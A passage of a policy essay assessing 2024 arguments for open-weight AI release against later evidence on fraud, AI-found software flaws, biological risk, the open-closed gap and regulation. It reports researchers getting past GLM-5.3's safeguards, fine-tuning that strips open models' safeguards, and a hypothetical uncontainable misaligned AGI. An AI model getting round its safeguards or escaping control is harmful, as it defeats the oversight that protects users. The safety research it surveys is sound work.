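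| Marginal risk | Evidence that people can get past closed models' safeguards | A comparison of scammers' costs and success with an open model, a closed model and no model |
| Ease of defence | A general expectation that safety technology will improve | New measures against scams and their likely effect |
| Uncertainty | A general warning about partial evidence | The assumptions behind the rating for fraud |

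The rating is the most doubtful entry. Eiras and colleagues base it on mature defences against "large-scale coordinated attacks", and treat an attack on one person as a separate, easier task. Language models could blur that distinction, because they can write thousands of tailored messages that a scammer once had to spend time on individually. An open model lets the scammer do this without a company watching, but how much that helps depends on how well companies monitor their own models and on what happens to the messages afterwards.

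One of the studies that Kapoor and colleagues scored, by Julian Hazell, was about spear-phishing, in which an email appears to come from someone who knows the victim. Hazell clearly described how unskilled criminals could plan a campaign and leave the writing to a model. But he did not analyse whether open models would help such criminals get past the protections in email services and operating systems. Kapoor and colleagues point out that those protections can catch phishing emails whether a person or a model wrote them.

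### The best reply open to the authors

Eiras and colleagues could fairly answer that nobody had the missing numbers in 2024. If their critics had not shown that open models added much risk, demanding exact figures before any release would have favoured closed developers by default. Restrictions also have drawbacks, such as preventing some research and products. Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan support much of this reply in *Are open foundation models actually more risky than closed ones?*, a post about a policy brief from December 2023. They considered the evidence for several risks overstated and warned against policies that would curb the benefits of open models without reducing the harms.

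The paper also argued that governments could often intervene more effectively downstream of a model's release. The model-sharing site Civitai, for instance, had let users offer rewards for models that made pornography of real people. A government could act against such rewards without restricting the release of general image models. This argument is a better answer to the problem of misuse than pointing out that closed models fail too, because it identifies who could reduce the harm and how.

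The ICML paper argues that developers should be "allowed and encouraged" to release their models, but the reply supports allowing release better than encouraging it. Weak evidence of added risk is a good reason to allow release. Encouraging it also requires reason to think that the benefits are larger, and Kapoor and colleagues describe the size of the economic benefits as largely undocumented. They acknowledge that their own method would not settle the matter, because it has no way to trade benefits against risks and leaves out the downsides of not releasing a model. It also cannot account for dangers that nobody has foreseen.

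A developer unsure whether to release a model openly has some reason to wait, because it can open a closed model later but cannot take back an open one. Waiting also delays the benefits, so the reason to wait is stronger when the possible harm is severe than when the model would just make spam cheaper to produce.

Policy experts have since largely accepted the comparison the paper argued for. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes a high-level consensus that the risks of openness should be judged by marginal risk. There has been less progress in measuring it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* still lists the added risk of open-weight models as unclear, and Tse and colleagues report that most evaluations do not compare models systematically with closed models and existing tools. They also point out that judging releases one at a time is difficult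 because each may add only a little risk to what is already available, while a long series of them adds a great deal.

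## May 2024 to December 2026: the extended version and how the predictions fared

Eiras and colleagues argued more strongly for open release in the extended version than in the ICML paper. They concluded that the benefits "significantly outweigh" the added risks, and they supported open release in the long term as well as in the near and mid term.

The paper asks governments to regulate how people use generative AI rather than how open models are developed. A developer would not be liable for someone else's illegal use of a model unless the model as developed encouraged misuse, or the developer had reason to suspect at the time that the training data or the model itself was illegal. Safety testing, documentation and consultation with affected communities would stay voluntary, out of concern that legal uncertainty would suppress a fragile field. As a notable exception to open access, the paper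 recommends that researchers who build specialised biological tools limit access to them where possible.

Eiras and colleagues accept that some harm will happen anyway and call for "comprehensive societal mechanisms" to support the victims, but they do not say who would pay. Under their rule, a fraud victim who could not find the fraudster would usually have no claim against the model's developer, so the victim or the public would bear the loss. The developer would also have less reason to test the model thoroughly before release.

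### The long-term case

For the long term, Eiras and colleagues assume that someone has built artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as a system that performs well on a wide range of cognitive or information tasks. They call the discussion "highly speculative". Much depends on whether researchers first achieve technical alignment, meaning that an AI system behaves as its creators and providers intend.

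The extended version predicts that if AGI arrives before alignment, nobody could contain it, so it would hardly matter whether its weights were public. Openness would help before that point, because many more scientists could work on alignment and would notice failures early, in weaker systems. If alignment comes first, the danger is that one company or government controls an obedient AGI and escapes all oversight. With open models, regulators could use AGI to check companies, and consumers could use it to protect themselves. The paper also expresses the hope that open AGI would help societies cooperate on problems such as climate change.

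Later work gives some support to the argument about research. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* credits the release of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 with enabling independent safety research on a system close to the best of its time. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their list of open-weight risks because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse.

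The argument about power is easier to dispute. If everyone has the same AGI, people can keep one another in check only where defence is about as easy as attack, and Seger's group doubted in 2023 that it would be. Tse and colleagues add that a developer who publishes weights gives them to every kind of user at once and cannot exclude anyone. In their view, open models strengthen defenders, but the net risk falls only if defenders adapt faster than the models improve and spread to attackers. They also note that the largest open models take substantial computing and expertise to run. A consumer with a copy of an AGI would still have far fewer computers than a corporation.

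Eiras and colleagues also include a table of eleven long-term risks short of extinction. They class four, including mass unemployment, as common to open and closed AGI, and seven, including social manipulation, as worse under closed AGI. They have no category for risks that are worse under open AGI, so the table could not have counted against openness.

### The threat table

The extended version sorts the threats people associate with AI into two groups. Informational threats, such as fraud and cyberattacks, occur mainly online. Material threats, such as biological weapons, require physical substances and equipment. Eiras and colleagues argue that AI adds little to material threats because an attacker's main difficulty is obtaining controlled materials. Some of their ratings are below.

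| Threat | Existing safeguards at scale | Skills and resources to attack an individual | Skills and resources to attack at scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial fraud | Excellent | Low to medium | Very high |
| Cyberattack or cyberwar | Excellent | Medium | Very high |
| Disinformation, deepfakes | Excellent | Low | Very high |
| Nuclear weapon | Excellent | Medium | Very high |
| Biological or chemical weapon | Very good | Medium | Very high |

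The paper describes the ratings as qualitative and gives no scoring method. The scale is also too coarse to separate very different tasks, since hacking one person and attacking one person with a nuclear weapon are both rated "medium". The paper's reasoning about two of the threats, cyberattacks and biological weapons, is more useful because later events can test it.

### Cyberattacks

Attackers value software flaws that nobody else has found, because no patch exists. Eiras and colleagues wrote that an attack using such a flaw could be worth more than $100,000, and that there was "no evidence to date" that AI could discover one. They reasoned that models do poorly outside their training data. They added that an attacker could still use AI to vary known attacks, but would have to search the internet for machines with outdated software, scanning that defenders easily detect.

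AI has since found many unknown software flaws. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model Anthropic announced in April 2026, helped selected defenders find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. According to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026), Z.AI reported that GLM-5.3 had found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 projects, some of them about 40 years old. Z.AI later published the model's weights.

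The argument about known flaws has also weakened. Firefox's developers publish the code of a security fix before users receive the update. Until then, even careful users have outdated software, so an attacker doesn't need to look for machines whose owners neglect updates. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, used GLM-5.3 to turn such fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each.

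Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, points out that an attacker with a working browser attack must still get people to visit a prepared website before it can harm them. In simulations by the security firm Irregular, GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once. This was Irregular's best result for an open model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

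Lambert had written a few weeks earlier that little had visibly changed in the month after the release of GLM-5.3's weights, and that even a leak of Mythos would have accelerated existing risks without creating a new kind of disaster. Many critical flaws were then disclosed, including one called PHP2Shell, and reported hacks rose. At the end of October, Lambert largely stood by this view but was "nervous about it".

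Lambert describes an exponential rise in known vulnerabilities that will take a long time to level off. Lambert's best guess is that more people and resources are going into repairs, and that even the reported strain on emergency responders looks like a sign that the system is working. So far the disruption has mostly affected those who run large digital products. This gives some support to the authors' confidence in existing defences. But defenders now have far more flaws to repair before attackers use them, which counts against the authors' expectation that AI would add little. A count of vulnerabilities does not show how many people found with open models.

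Eiras and colleagues had also expected open models' safeguards to catch up with those of closed models. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time. None of these techniques worked on the safeguarded Claude models they tested. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which chose the tests and competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.AI, but the difference in results is large.

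### Biological weapons

Eiras and colleagues thought AI even less useful for biological weapons than for cyberattacks. They said that materials are hard to get and laboratory work is hard to scale up. They also expected models to struggle with new predictions in biology, but said future progress could change their assessment.

By 2025 the leading closed developers had become less confident. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes three of them. Anthropic "could not rule out" that Claude Opus 4 could significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain or make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as highly capable in biology and chemistry as a precaution, and Google DeepMind thought a model might give novices dangerous help within a few months.

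These precautionary judgements show that developers no longer regarded the risk as remote. They do not show that a chatbot would help a novice succeed at laboratory work they could not do with a search engine, and neither do multiple-choice tests of biological knowledge. The warnings therefore do not refute the paper's point about materials and practical skill, but they make its assurance that AI "does little" look too firm.

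### The gap between open and closed models

The ICML paper predicted that the performance gap between open and closed models would narrow significantly. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the gap in days, by looking up when a publicly available closed model had first matched each major open-weight release since May 2024 on an index of general ability.

Two government bodies have made similar comparisons using Z.AI's earlier model, GLM-5.2. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reported its tests in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model's cyberattack skills. Barry, at the research group Epoch AI, tested the same skills in GLM-5.3 for *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

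| Open-weight model | Ability | Lag behind closed models | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | General | 71 days at release | Raschka |
| DeepSeek-R1 | General | 130 days at release | Raschka |
| GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months | CAISI |
| Kimi K3 | General | 95 days at release | Raschka |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 64 days at release, 93 on 3 December 2026 | Raschka |
| Amazon Ergo | General | 175 days at release, 177 on 3 December 2026 | Raschka |
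| GLM-5.2 | Cyber | About 4 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months | Barry |

Raschka's figures do not show the gap narrowing steadily. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model of December 2026, was about as far behind at release as Llama 3.1 had been in 2024. A two-month lag may also mean a larger difference in ability when models are improving faster, and companies may have had stronger unreleased models. The forecast does better on cyberattack skills, for which AISI had found a gap of six to ten months among open-weight models released between January and September 2025. Barry's higher figure comes from a different index, so it does not show that the gap widened again.

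"Near to Mid-term Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI" treats a smaller gap between open and closed models as good news, but it also gives defenders less time to prepare for cyberattacks. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos so that trusted defenders could fix software before attackers had a similar model. According to Fasano and colleagues, that head start lasted about five months.

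### Whether the mid-term has ended

"Near to Mid-term Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI" defines the long term as beginning with a technological advance that makes AI dramatically more capable. The gain in capability is hard to dispute, because a model with public weights can now build working attacks unaided, whereas in 2024 the paper expressed doubt that AI could find a new flaw at all.

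It is harder to say whether a technological advance in their sense produced it. Tse and colleagues describe the best models as relying increasingly on long internal reasoning before they answer. This could be seen as a new paradigm, or as more of the same, since developers still use large neural networks and already used reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to align chatbots in 2022. If the long term requires AGI, as the extended version assumes, there is also evidence that it has not arrived. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch AI gave six models 11 realistic tasks from its own work and concluded that they could not yet automate the organisation.

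If the long term has begun, the ICML paper's recommendation no longer applies. If the mid-term continues, the recommendation is still weakened, because this stage includes dangers that the paper left out of its account of mid-term safety. Either way, the new risk assessment that its impact statement called for is due. The extended version would still favour release, but because of its more speculative argument about power and alignment.

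### Safeguards that survive release

Nobody has found a way to recall published weights, so researchers have tried to make models safer before release in ways that later users cannot easily undo. O'Brien and colleagues, from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, removed dangerous material from the training data so that the model would never learn it.

They filtered the data in two steps. A program flagged any document containing at least two terms from a list of biological keywords, and a small language model then judged whether the flagged text was about the unwanted topics. The filtering took less than one per cent of the computing used for training. Under the strictest setting they skipped the second step and dropped every flagged document, between 8 and 9 per cent of the total. They then trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on filtered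 and some on unfiltered data, and tried to teach the missing biology to the models trained on filtered data.

Earlier safeguards had failed within a few hundred steps of such fine-tuning. The filtered models resisted it for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of text, which Christ Church's *Open-Source AI Safety* (2025) equates to 25,000 scientific papers. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. But a filtered model could still use dangerous information from the prompt or a search tool. A second technique, which disrupts the model's processing of harmful material, helped against this, but no defence they tested withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied documents. The models were also small, and the researchers measured knowledge related to biological threats, not the ability to make a weapon.

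*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reports mixed results elsewhere. Filtering seems to work for whole fields of science but not for simpler tendencies such as toxicity, and one attempt failed on OpenAI's gpt-oss. Filtering may be least suited to preventing cyberattacks, because a model needs much the same knowledge to attack a system as to defend it.

In their November 2026 framework, Tse and colleagues assume that open models have weak safeguards and adjust release decisions to account for this. They advise developers to judge an open model by the most harm a well-resourced person could do with it after fine-tuning, and to set lower danger thresholds than for a closed model. A skilled team can remove the safeguards and republish the model for people with no skill to use. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend releasing models of intermediate risk in stages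 or only to approved users, and suspending release above a "red line", which the extended version does not have.

Z.AI, which co-wrote the framework, offers GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company delayed releasing the weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its controls. Vetted security partners tried the model first. Fasano and colleagues easily got past the finished model's safeguards, so the delay probably did more to prepare defenders than to secure the weights.

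### Policy in 2026

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is more cautious than the extended version. As Tse and colleagues summarise it, the benefits of openness may outweigh the added risk, whereas Eiras and colleagues were confident that they do. The report also treats it as unsettled who is responsible when someone modifies an open model to do harm, while the extended version called for a clear exemption for developers in such cases.

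The European Union has not followed the paper's advice to keep safety practices voluntary, at least for the most capable models. According to Tse and colleagues, the AI Act's Code of Practice requires providers of open models with systemic risk to evaluate them, test them against attacks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. Someone who significantly changes a model's capabilities or risks becomes its provider. This puts some responsibility on people who modify models, as the paper advocated, but the original developer also has duties.

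In the United States, CAISI evaluates open-weight models after their release. It published its assessment of GLM-5.2 three weeks after the weights came out. A test at that stage can warn users and help defenders prepare, but cannot keep the model from spreading.

### The authors and Meta since 2024

Open-weight safety researchers cite the 2024 work mostly as a general account of risks and benefits. O'Brien and colleagues cite it once for the benefits of open models and once for their dangers, each time in a list with other papers. Its influence on policy is hard to trace.

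Meta, which brought the authors together, no longer leads in open-weight models. The strongest American open-weight model in December 2026 was Amazon's Ergo, which by Raschka's measure was about three months behind the leading Chinese model.

Jakob Foerster, the last-named author of the extended version, has since put its advice into practice. In June 2026 the British government chose his proposal for one of two laboratories that will share £60 million over six years. The British Open-ended Learning and Discovery Lab (BOLD) is a joint venture between Oxford, UCL and Imperial College London. According to the University of Oxford's announcement, *Oxford to host new UK AI Research Lab*, it plans to publish model weights, training software, benchmarks and evaluation data. That is more than most companies release, though the announcement does not mention training data.

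Foerster wants the lab to look for "new paradigms for learning", including alternatives to backpropagation (the standard way of adjusting a network's weights), instead of only scaling up existing methods. In 2024 he and his co-authors named a novel paradigm as one of the advances that could begin the long term. If BOLD succeeds, it may have to decide whether to publish a model of a kind that the ICML paper's recommendation did not cover.
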